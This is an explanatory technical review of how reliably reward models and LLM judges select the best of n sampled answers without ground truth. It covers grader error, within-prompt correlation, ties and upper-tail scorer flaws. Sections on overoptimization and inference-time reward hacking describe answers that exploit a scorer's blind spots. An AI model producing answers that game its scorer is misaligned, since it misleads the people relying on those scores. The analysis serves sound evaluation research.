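# How reliably reward models select among sampled answers when no ground truth is available

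## Choosing among samples with a learned score

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, some better than others. Best-of-n draws n answers to one prompt, has a second model score each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Some papers call the same procedure rejection sampling or re-ranking. The number n is called the sample budget, and any learned model that scores the answers is called a scorer.

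Selection then depends on the scorer. It is easy when a program can compare each answer with a key. The usual case is harder, because nobody can check the answers at the time of selection and the score is the only basis for choosing.

### Coverage and selection

Drawing many samples is useful because it raises coverage, the chance that at least one of the n candidates is correct. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.27 and n = 10, that is 96%. Real coverage is lower because p differs from question to question. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, but its coverage at ten samples is only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems,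 so ten attempts at those help very little. Coverage keeps rising with more samples, and on MATH it eventually reaches 98%.

But the user receives only one answer, so Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks it if it does. Drawing more samples raises the first probability but does not by itself raise the second. On the same MATH problems, majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer, stays near 43% while coverage rises to 98%.

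*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how a grader's errors affect selection. It drew 32 samples per question from a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and selected among them with a perfect grader, then with some of that grader's verdicts flipped. Accuracy with the perfect grader was 77.2%, equal to the coverage. It fell to 53.1% with 10% of the verdicts flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. With half flipped, it was 21.1%, statistically the same as not selecting at all. Majority voting, which needs no grader, got 45.5% on these questions, so it was more accurate than a grader that was wrong 30% of the time.

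A 10% error rate is enough to cause the fall from 77% to 53% because wrong candidates far outnumber right ones on hard questions. If the model gets a question right one time in twenty, a hundred samples contain about 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones. A grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random accepts on average 4.5 of the right answers and 9.5 of the wrong ones, so a random pick among the accepted answers is correct about 32% of the time. Iyengar proves that the success rate rises towards this ratio with more samples but never exceeds it. Random flips are also a fairly favorable assumption. Real scorers make systematic errors, and picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select for them, which can lead to overoptimization, where true quality falls while the selected score keeps rising.

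### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model is a network trained, usually on human or AI preferences, to output a number for how good an answer is. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. A learned verifier is trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. These categories overlap. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, for instance, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, but with the loss function used to train reward models on preferences.

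Different kinds of scorer need very different amounts of compute. The paper's verifier reads each answer once and outputs a number. Scoring 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took 2% of the compute used to write them. A generative verifier, which writes a critique before its verdict, needed over 50% more compute than writing the solutions did. Choosing the best of 32 samples with the paper's verifier raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 51.9% for a single sample to 60.8%, but majority voting over 32 samples reached 66.6%. Voting only works when final answers are short enough to match, so it is not an alternative to a learned score for tasks such as essay writing, where no two samples agree word for word.

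Whether reward models or judges perform better depends on the domain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared them on prompts that mostly come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a random pick scores 25%. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% over six domains. The best general-purpose model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5% but led in mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. Both models now have successors, so the exact figures matter less than the change in ranking between domains.

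Picking the top-scored candidate is older than today's language models. Montgomery and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson for it. Three OpenAI papers are early examples of its use with large language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested those models by running best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples and asking people whether they liked the selected summaries. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger, although for their 6-billion-parameter model the benefit peaked at 400 samples and then shrank. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021),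 in *WebGPT*, applied the method to long answers with web references. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to unselected answers from the same model 68% of the time.

### Where the numbers come from

A reward model learns from pairs. An annotator, human or machine, looks at two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. Training then fits a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

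P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). A one-point lead for the first answer corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers it, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

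The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no absolute zero. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that such an offset, even if it differs for every prompt, changes neither the accuracy on pairs nor the best-of-n pick, and that the training objective does not determine it. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but a single shift for all prompts leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged.

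The offsets can still carry some information about quality, although pairwise training does not guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts. The subtraction lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned from preference pairs alone. A verifier that outputs a probability of correctness differs from these models because its scale is, in principle, fixed.

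### Four candidates

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example that helps define the terms. A model has produced four answers to one prompt, with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. True quality means whatever the selection should maximise, such as correctness or human preference. A random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74. The table adds three imaginary scorers: one perfect, one that ties all four answers, and one that reverses the order of the first two.

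| Scorer | Scores, in order of true quality | Expected quality of pick | Rank accuracy | Recovery | Score gap | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.90 | 6 of 6 pairs | 100% | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Tying | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.74 | 3 of 6 (a tie counts half) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing | 0.5, 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.70 | 5 of 6 pairs | −27% | 1.5 | 0.70 |

Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of better and worse answers that the scorer puts in the right order. It is one measure of within-prompt ranking, or how well scores order the candidates for the same prompt. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the selection achieves. The reversing scorer gets five of the six pairs right, but its selection is worse than a random pick, with a recovery of (0.70 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or −27%. A scorer that put the 0.90 answer first and the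 other three in reverse order would get three pairs right and have a recovery of 100%.

The ranking mistake in this example lowers recovery so much because one answer is far better than the rest. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, swapping the top two answers would still leave a recovery of 33%. The effect of a ranking mistake depends on where in the ranking it occurs and how much the answers differ in quality.

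The last two columns can be computed without knowing true quality. The score gap is the difference between the top score and a comparison score for the same prompt, usually the second highest. The score spread is the variance or standard deviation of the scores for one prompt (the table gives the standard deviation). Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) study the ranking of possible diagnoses in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They note that the gap has the advantage of removing any offset that all candidates share. They also warn that when a language model is sampled repeatedly, the two highest-scoring answers are usually the same string, so there is no real runner-up. The gap also depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching the scores at the top and compressing them at the bottom doesn't change the best-of-n pick, but it can change which prompts have a large gap.

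In the table, the perfect scorer and the reversing scorer produce the same four scores, so they have the same gap and spread, but they assign two of the scores to different answers. Without outside knowledge of the answers or the scorer, we cannot tell from the scores which scorer produced them.

As n grows, best-of-n picks from a smaller and smaller fraction of top-scoring answers, called the upper tail. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the average true quality of the answers in this fraction by the average over all answers, so a value of 1 is equivalent to picking at random. In the small example, the top half gives 1.08 for both the perfect scorer and the reversing scorer. The top quarter, which is a single answer, gives 1.21 for the perfect scorer and 0.94 for the reversing scorer.

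### What it means to have no labels

A few tasks have a sound checker, such as a proof assistant for formal proofs or an answer key for numerical exercises. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that most deployed systems have no such checker, and that many existing checkers test a proxy for correctness, as when a wrong program passes a finite set of tests. In practice, "no ground-truth labels" means that nobody can establish which candidate is right at the time of selection.

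Some labels may be available even when the questions being answered have no ground truth. Someone about to run best-of-n on ten thousand questions may well be able to pay an expert to mark the answers to a few dozen beforehand. Iyengar's method starts from such a pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task on a set of tasks with known answers. Iyengar uses the pilot to estimate how often the generator is right and how often the scorer errs, then calculates how to allocate the budget on new tasks. How well the pilot results apply to a new question depends on how closely it resembles the pilot tasks, which someone has to judge.

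### Four views of when to trust the pick

One view is that a scorer will select well if it accurately ranks the answers to a single prompt. This accuracy must be measured within each prompt, because agreement measured across prompts can look much better. Another view is that only the highest scores matter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) accordingly treats best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Others use the scores themselves to judge whether a selection is reliable, and would trust it when, for example, the top answer leads by a wide gap. The most cautious view is that a scorer should be trusted only after it has performed well on labelled examples, whatever its scores look like.

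These views overlap, and one paper can support two of them. Jiang and colleagues found the gap more useful than the top score for deciding when to accept a diagnosis, but they also proved that unlabelled scores alone cannot determine whether switching between the two will help. The views differ on several partly empirical questions. One is whether widely spread scores for a prompt reflect real differences in quality or a noisy scorer. Another is how to interpret agreement among scorers, which may mean that the chosen answer is right or that they share a blind spot, and it is unclear how much anyone can tell without labels. It also matters how often real reward models do worse as samples are added, since a rare failure would hardly justify a pilot. Finally, most of the evidence concerns finished answers, whereas in step-by-step search a process reward model scores partial ones and each choice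 limits the next.

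## The view that a scorer which ranks well selects well

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it seems natural to choose a scorer by how well it ranks answers. A short calculation shows how strong this argument is when quality and score follow regular patterns.

### The gain when scores and quality are normal

Suppose that, for one prompt, the true quality Q of an answer and its score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Let μ be the average quality of the answers to this prompt and σ its standard deviation. Let Z be the score after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Joint normality then lets us write

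Q = μ + σ · (r · Z + √(1 − r²) · W)

where W is a standard normal variable independent of Z. The term with Z is the part of quality that the score tracks, and W stands for everything that it misses. Best-of-n returns the answer with the largest Z. Because W is independent of Z, it still averages zero in the selected answer. The average Z of the selected answer is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, m(n). Therefore

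expected gain over a random pick = r · σ · m(n)

A perfect scorer has r = 1 and gains σ · m(n). Recovery is a scorer's gain, r · σ · m(n), divided by the perfect scorer's gain, so it equals r. Landesberg gives this result as a baseline for real judges. The table shows the expected gain in units of σ.

| Sample budget n | m(n), the gain of a perfect scorer | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
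| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.63 |

Even the weak scorer in the last column produces a gain at every n, and the gain grows with n. More samples can partly make up for a poor scorer, but slowly. Going from 16 to 64 samples raises the gain by about a third, as much as raising r from 0.50 to 0.66 with n fixed. A scorer with a higher r is better at every n. Since recovery doesn't depend on n, a trial with four samples per prompt would be enough to predict recovery with 64.

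We can use the same model to convert rank accuracy into recovery. The differences in quality and in score between two answers are also jointly normal with correlation r, so rank accuracy, the probability that the two differences have the same sign, is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A rank accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to a recovery of 31%, 70% to 59%, and 80% to 81%. On these assumptions, the share of pairs a scorer orders correctly on a benchmark determines its recovery in best-of-n selection.

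The formula for the gain holds whenever the scores are normally distributed and expected quality rises linearly with the score, which is somewhat more general than its derivation suggests. But the relationship has to stay linear up to the highest scores, and a scorer can rank well on average even when it doesn't.

### What ranking benchmarks predict

Benchmarks for reward models usually present a prompt with a good answer and one or more bad ones, then count how often the good answer scores highest. RewardBench 2 has one correct answer among four, so it is close to best-of-4 selection. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished queries from chatbot users, so they are less likely to have appeared in a reward model's training data or to overlap with the tasks used to check the benchmark.

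Malik and colleagues ran that check on 113 reward models. They drew 16 answers per prompt from one 8-billion-parameter model on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following, and had each reward model pick one. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated strongly with the average task performance of its picks (Pearson correlation 0.87). Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

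This is the best direct evidence that ranking benchmarks predict selection. But the 113 models' benchmark scores varied widely, and a high correlation over a wide range is less informative about the choice between two good models. The correlation also compares scorers only with one another. Someone who picks a scorer from the top of the list probably gets a better one, but doesn't know whether it will recover 20% or 70% of the possible gain on their own prompts.

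Another frequently cited correlation concerns training rather than selection. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called PPE and reported that it had a 77% correlation with "downstream performance". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers used nine reward models to choose training pairs for nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the trained models. The 77% is the benchmark's correlation with the results of those votes. The distinction matters because Malik and colleagues found that their own benchmark predicted training results much less well than best-of-16 results. Among the 17 reward models they used for reinforcement learning, middling and good ones gave similar results,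 and high-scoring ones often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the model being trained.

In PPE, accuracy on individual pairs predicted the votes best, while measures of how well a scorer ranks whole language models barely predicted them. One reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with people on only 66.6% of pairs of answers, but its ranking of 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. A ranking of models averages over thousands of comparisons, so mistakes on individual pairs largely cancel. Best-of-n selects an answer separately for each prompt, so mistakes on different prompts cannot cancel.

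The other benchmarks offer weaker evidence. *RM-Bench* (2024) shows in a plot that reward models with higher benchmark scores give larger improvements from best-of-n selection in coding and mathematics, but reports no correlation coefficient. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking by performance in best-of-n selection. The agreement is 0.92 by NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking, but only 0.26 by Spearman correlation. NDCG is a lenient measure here, since a competing benchmark scores 0.66 on it with a Spearman correlation of 0.09. All the reported Spearman values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily be chance.

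Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, measure pair accuracy and best-of-4 accuracy on the same data, though they do not report a correlation with downstream results. Each of their 1,097 test items has four answers in different styles, such as formal and terse or casual and wordy, and each answer has a prompt written to make it the most suitable of the four. Among 24 scorers, the highest pair accuracy was 70.0% and the highest best-of-4 accuracy was 49.3%. Zhou and Li take the gap as a sign that good pair accuracy may not carry over to selection.

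Most of the gap is expected, however, because the right answer in a group of four has to beat three others. If all scores have equal normal noise and the right answer has a constant advantage, a scorer that gets 70% of pairs right will put the right answer first in about 47% of groups. The scorer with the best pair accuracy did so in 49.2%. The two measures also rank scorers almost identically. Among the 15 scorers in the main results, only two neighboring pairs change places when best-of-4 accuracy replaces pair accuracy, and the scorers in each pair are within 0.2 points of each other. So RMGAP shows that current scorers are poor at recognizing a requested style, but it gives little reason to distrust pair accuracy as a guide to selection.

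### Agreement across prompts and within them

A more serious objection is that people often check a scorer with the wrong measure of ranking. They score many answers to many prompts, correlate the scores with reference labels over the whole set, and consider a moderate correlation enough to justify using the scorer for selection. Landesberg tested this practice on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

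The study used four ordinary answers per prompt. Two came from the same version of Llama-3.3-70B, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels were scores between 0 and 1, released with the answers by an earlier evaluation. Landesberg took these labels as given, so "true quality" here means agreement with the stored scores.

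Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many teams would accept. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). That pick was the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Both results can be true because each score, like each label, is the sum of the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Some prompts get poor answers from every model and others get good answers from every model. A judge that gives lower scores on the first kind of prompt will agree with the labels on the averages, but the average is the same for all candidates, so only the deviations affect the best-of-n pick. The correlation between the judge's deviations and those of the labels, called the within-prompt correlation,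 was 0.27.

Differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance of the judge's scores and 81% of the variance of the labels. The remaining 26% and 19% came from differences between candidates for the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation therefore contributes only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. If that part stayed the same, a judge that ordered candidates at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one whose within-prompt scores correlated perfectly with the labels would reach only 0.63. Landesberg proves that for any overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct cases with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

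Adding easy comparisons further inflates the result of the usual check. The dataset also contains a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four ordinary answers. Ranking benchmarks have the same problem if their wrong answers are easier to spot than the mistakes in repeated samples from one model. PPE partly avoids this by including 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single model, and programs that check which answers are correct. The best scorer that Frick and colleagues tested ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 69% of pairs from this set.

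Landesberg's criticism supports the view that good ranking means good selection, provided that the ranking is within prompts. The normal formula predicts a recovery of 27% for GPT-5, and the measured recovery was 21.0%. The paper also reports the within-prompt correlation and recovery in several other settings, so the formula can be tested more widely.

| Judge or dataset | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
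|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main study | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 500 of the prompts | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same 500 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same 500 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same 500 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, same 500 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| PPE mathematics problems, 4 answers each | 0.30 | 31.8% |
| RewardBench 2, 300 prompts | 0.63 | 86.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 300 prompts, 2 answers each | 0.62 | 49.5% |
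| New samples from one model, 24 prompts | 0.29 | 2.2% |

In the first seven rows, recovery is within about six percentage points of the correlation. This is surprisingly close for such a simple formula, especially since the mathematics labels are either right or wrong and so cannot be normally distributed. RewardBench 2 is an exception, with recovery higher than the correlation predicts. A scorer that ranks the right answer first usually gets the full gain on that benchmark, even if it gives the wrong answers very different scores, which lowers the correlation.

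The last row is more worrying because it is closest to how people use best-of-n. Landesberg drew four new answers per prompt from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but recovery was almost zero. With only 24 prompts, this may be chance. But another cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, also recovered just 2% at a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 against GPT-5.2's reference scores, so the formula can greatly overestimate recovery for weak judges.

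Landesberg suggests, as a rule of thumb, that best-of-4 becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The paper estimates that 50% recovery requires a correlation of 0.42 and 75% recovery requires 0.76. These thresholds are rough, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%, although the estimated requirement for 25% recovery is only 0.17.

### Ties and pairwise judging

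The shortfall from 27% to 21% arose partly because the judge often gave several candidates the same score. GPT-5 could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. About 67% of the pairs of candidates for a prompt had equal scores, compared with 16% for the reference labels. When candidates tie for the top score, best-of-n has to pick among them at random.

Ties lower recovery even at a fixed correlation. In the formula, m(n) is the expected top score in standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.03 for four normally distributed scores. If a judge has only two grades and gives the higher one to 70% of answers, at least one of four candidates will almost always get the higher grade, but so will most of the others, and the expected top score is only 0.64. At a correlation of 0.27, this judge would recover about 17% instead of 27% if the labels were normally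 distributed.

The way a benchmark counts ties can therefore change its results. On pairs with different scores, GPT-5 agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time. Under the normal model, that accuracy implies a recovery of about 53%. Counting ties as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2% and the implied recovery to about 16%, much closer to the measured 21%. Zhou and Li count a tie as a failure, which probably explains why a small language model that rated each answer separately got only 44% of pairs right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

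A tie may mean that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or that it can but its scale doesn't show the difference. To find out which, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers in each of 7,000 pairs together, asked which was better, and compared these verdicts with the scores GPT-5 gave the answers separately.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy, with a tie as half right | Recovery, best of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
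| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores were equal but the labels differed. Direct comparison produced a verdict on nearly all of these, and 78.5% of the verdicts were right. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

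With four candidates, the evidence for having judges compare answers directly is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the candidates by their wins in the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. In a stricter test that compared every pair of candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

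These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far from its 21.0% in the main study that the two set-ups are hardly comparable. The strict test does show that removing ties helps only if the new verdicts are accurate enough. Averaging several scores can also remove ties. On a sample of 500 prompts, the top score was tied in 99% of cases when GPT-5 rated each answer once, and in 29% when Landesberg averaged five ratings. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, with five times as many calls to the judge.

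Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help with selection, but it can improve the overall correlation, which is the number people look at. When Landesberg applied a standard order-preserving calibration to the five judges on the shared 500 prompts, their overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Selection across prompts

Prompt averages do matter for the related task of keeping the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts, for instance to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting them did harm for this task.

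They also tested whether training can improve this kind of selection. They used groups of four answers to the same prompt, with a human helpfulness rating for each answer. The squared difference between a group's scores and ratings has two parts, the error in the answers' deviations from the prompt average and the error in that average. The researchers trained one set of reward models on both parts, a second set on the first part alone, and a third set on both parts but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts.

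The models trained without prompt averages ordered answers within a prompt best, with a pair accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3% for those trained on both parts. But when each model kept its top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts, the answers kept by the models trained without averages were on average 0.118 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those kept by the models trained on both parts. Models trained with shuffled averages did about as badly as those trained without any, so the benefit came from matching each average to the right prompt. These figures are for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with 0.6 billion gave similar results, and both differences had the same sign for all five random seeds at both sizes.

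Choosing a model by within-prompt accuracy would therefore give the wrong one for this task, just as choosing by overall correlation can give the wrong one for best-of-n. The mistake mattered less among scorers that developers had already released. Over a panel of nine, choosing by the quality of the selected set instead of by within-prompt accuracy gained 0.04 points, and the gain disappeared when the researchers left out the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating.

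The same study suggests that scores also differ widely between prompts for scorers other than GPT-5 and on data other than Landesberg's. For 18 released scorers, differences between prompts made up 45% to 65% of the variance in scores, compared with 26% for human ratings of the same answers. On a second dataset, the share was 34% to 64% for the six main reward models, although the human ratings hardly varied between prompts. Much of the variation in a reward model's scores between prompts is thus unrelated to rated quality, which is another reason to measure how well a scorer ranks answers within each prompt before using it for best-of-n.

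## The view that the highest scores decide the outcome

Rank accuracy gives every pair of answers the same weight, wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but best-of-n with many samples almost always selects an answer from the top few percent of scores. A scorer can therefore order most answers well and still select badly if its scores for that small group are wrong. On this view, average ranking ability is the wrong thing to measure once n is large.

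### Value as a weighted average over quantiles

Each answer to a prompt has a quantile u, the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the model's answers. If no two answers tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever scale the scorer uses. Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at quantile u.

Best-of-n returns the answer with the largest of n independent quantiles. The largest one lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n · u^(n−1), so this is the probability density of the selected answer's quantile. Averaging quality with this density gives the expected true quality of the selected answer:

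V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used an earlier form of this identity in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, mapping the scores to a uniform distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) credit them for it in *Whether or Where?* and use it to study which scorers fail and at what n.

In this identity, the language model and the scorer together determine the curve Q, while n determines only how much weight each part of the curve gets. The table shows the probability that the selected answer comes from the top 10%, 1% or 0.1% of scores.

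| Sample budget n | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 92% | 23% |

When a reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers, the selected answer has about a 50% chance of scoring above the 99th percentile. Rank accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model orders answers in that range, because only about 2% of random pairs include one.

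A hypothetical scorer shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that each answer's true quality equals the quantile of its score, except that the top 1% of scores go to answers with quality 0. This scorer orders 98% of pairs correctly. The next table compares it with a scorer without this flaw.

| Sample budget n | Expected quality, no flaw | Expected quality, flawed top 1% |
|---|---|---|
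| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With four samples, the flawed scorer looks nearly as good as the other scorer, but it does hardly better than a random pick with 64 samples and far worse with 256. A trial with four samples would therefore be misleading, although it is enough in the normal model. In that model, Q(u) = μ + r · σ · Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ⁻¹ converts a quantile into standard deviations from the mean. This curve keeps rising through the highest quantiles, so the model rules out flaws of this kind by assumption.

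Gui and colleagues prove a bound on how well a small trial can detect a flaw in the highest scores. If the Q curves of two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their expected values at n samples differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of quality, which is less than n · δ times that range. A flaw in the top 0.1% can therefore change the result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the range, and it has its full effect only when n is well above 1,000. They also show that for any scorer tested up to some budget, another could give almost identical results up to that budget but fall back to the value of a random pick at larger budgets, so no test on a finite pool of answers can rule out a later decline.

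By the same reasoning, the danger is limited when n is small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only answers that the language model produces, so the chance of finding a rare answer that exploits the scorer depends on how often the model writes one and on the number of samples. If the model writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 64 samples will include one 0.6% of the time, but a set of 10,000 will include at least one 63% of the time.

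### When an extra sample lowers the value

Suppose n answers are already in hand and the model writes one more. The pick changes only if the new answer outscores the current leader. For any quantile u, the leader is below u with probability uⁿ and the new answer is above u with probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q that the pick jumps across gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ · (1 − u) dQ(u)

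where dQ(u) is the change in Q at u. The weight uⁿ · (1 − u) is never negative. If Q never falls as u rises, no extra sample can lower the expected value, so the value can fall with n only if Q turns down somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1). Going from 99 samples to 100 therefore depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

A dip in the middle of Q may never cause a dip in V, because the rise on either side can outweigh it. But if Q is still falling at the highest scores, V must eventually fall too. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, so once one extra sample fails to help, no later one will.

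Khalaf and colleagues had earlier listed four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They also state a theorem that for any bounded true quality, V is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is too strong as stated. If Q(u) = 0.6 + u − 2u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the identity gives an expected quality of 0.93 for one sample, 0.95 for two, 0.27 for 100 and 0.53 for 1,000, so V rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold when Q itself turns at most once.

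The identity also holds for a Q curve averaged over many prompts, but that curve may well change direction more than once. If Q peaks at a low quantile on easy prompts and at a high one on hard prompts, the average can have two peaks. A benchmark average can then hide that extra samples help on one group and hurt on the other.

### What a very high score reveals

Khalaf and colleagues compare overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is usually someone who overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. Similarly, the top-scored answer usually has a score that is too high. This alone doesn't make best-of-n harmful, because in the normal model the top answer's true quality still rises with n, even though its score is too high on average. Best-of-n starts to do harm when a higher score is evidence of a worse answer.

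Whether that happens depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Suppose a score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an error. A very high score can then come from a good answer or a large error. If large errors are rare enough, a good answer is the more likely explanation.

Take a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, with quality 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with score s needs an error of s − 1, and a wrong one needs an error of s. If errors have density p, whether or not the answer is right, Bayes' rule gives

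odds that the answer is right = (0.2 / 0.8) · p(s − 1) / p(s)

The table gives this result for three error distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column uses normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, so the calculation must use each answer's own density.

| Score s | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal error, larger for wrong answers |
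|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 51% | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 53% | 51% | 61% | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 51% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 89% | 51% | 42% | 13% |
| 6 | 98% | 51% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% | 27% | under 0.1% |

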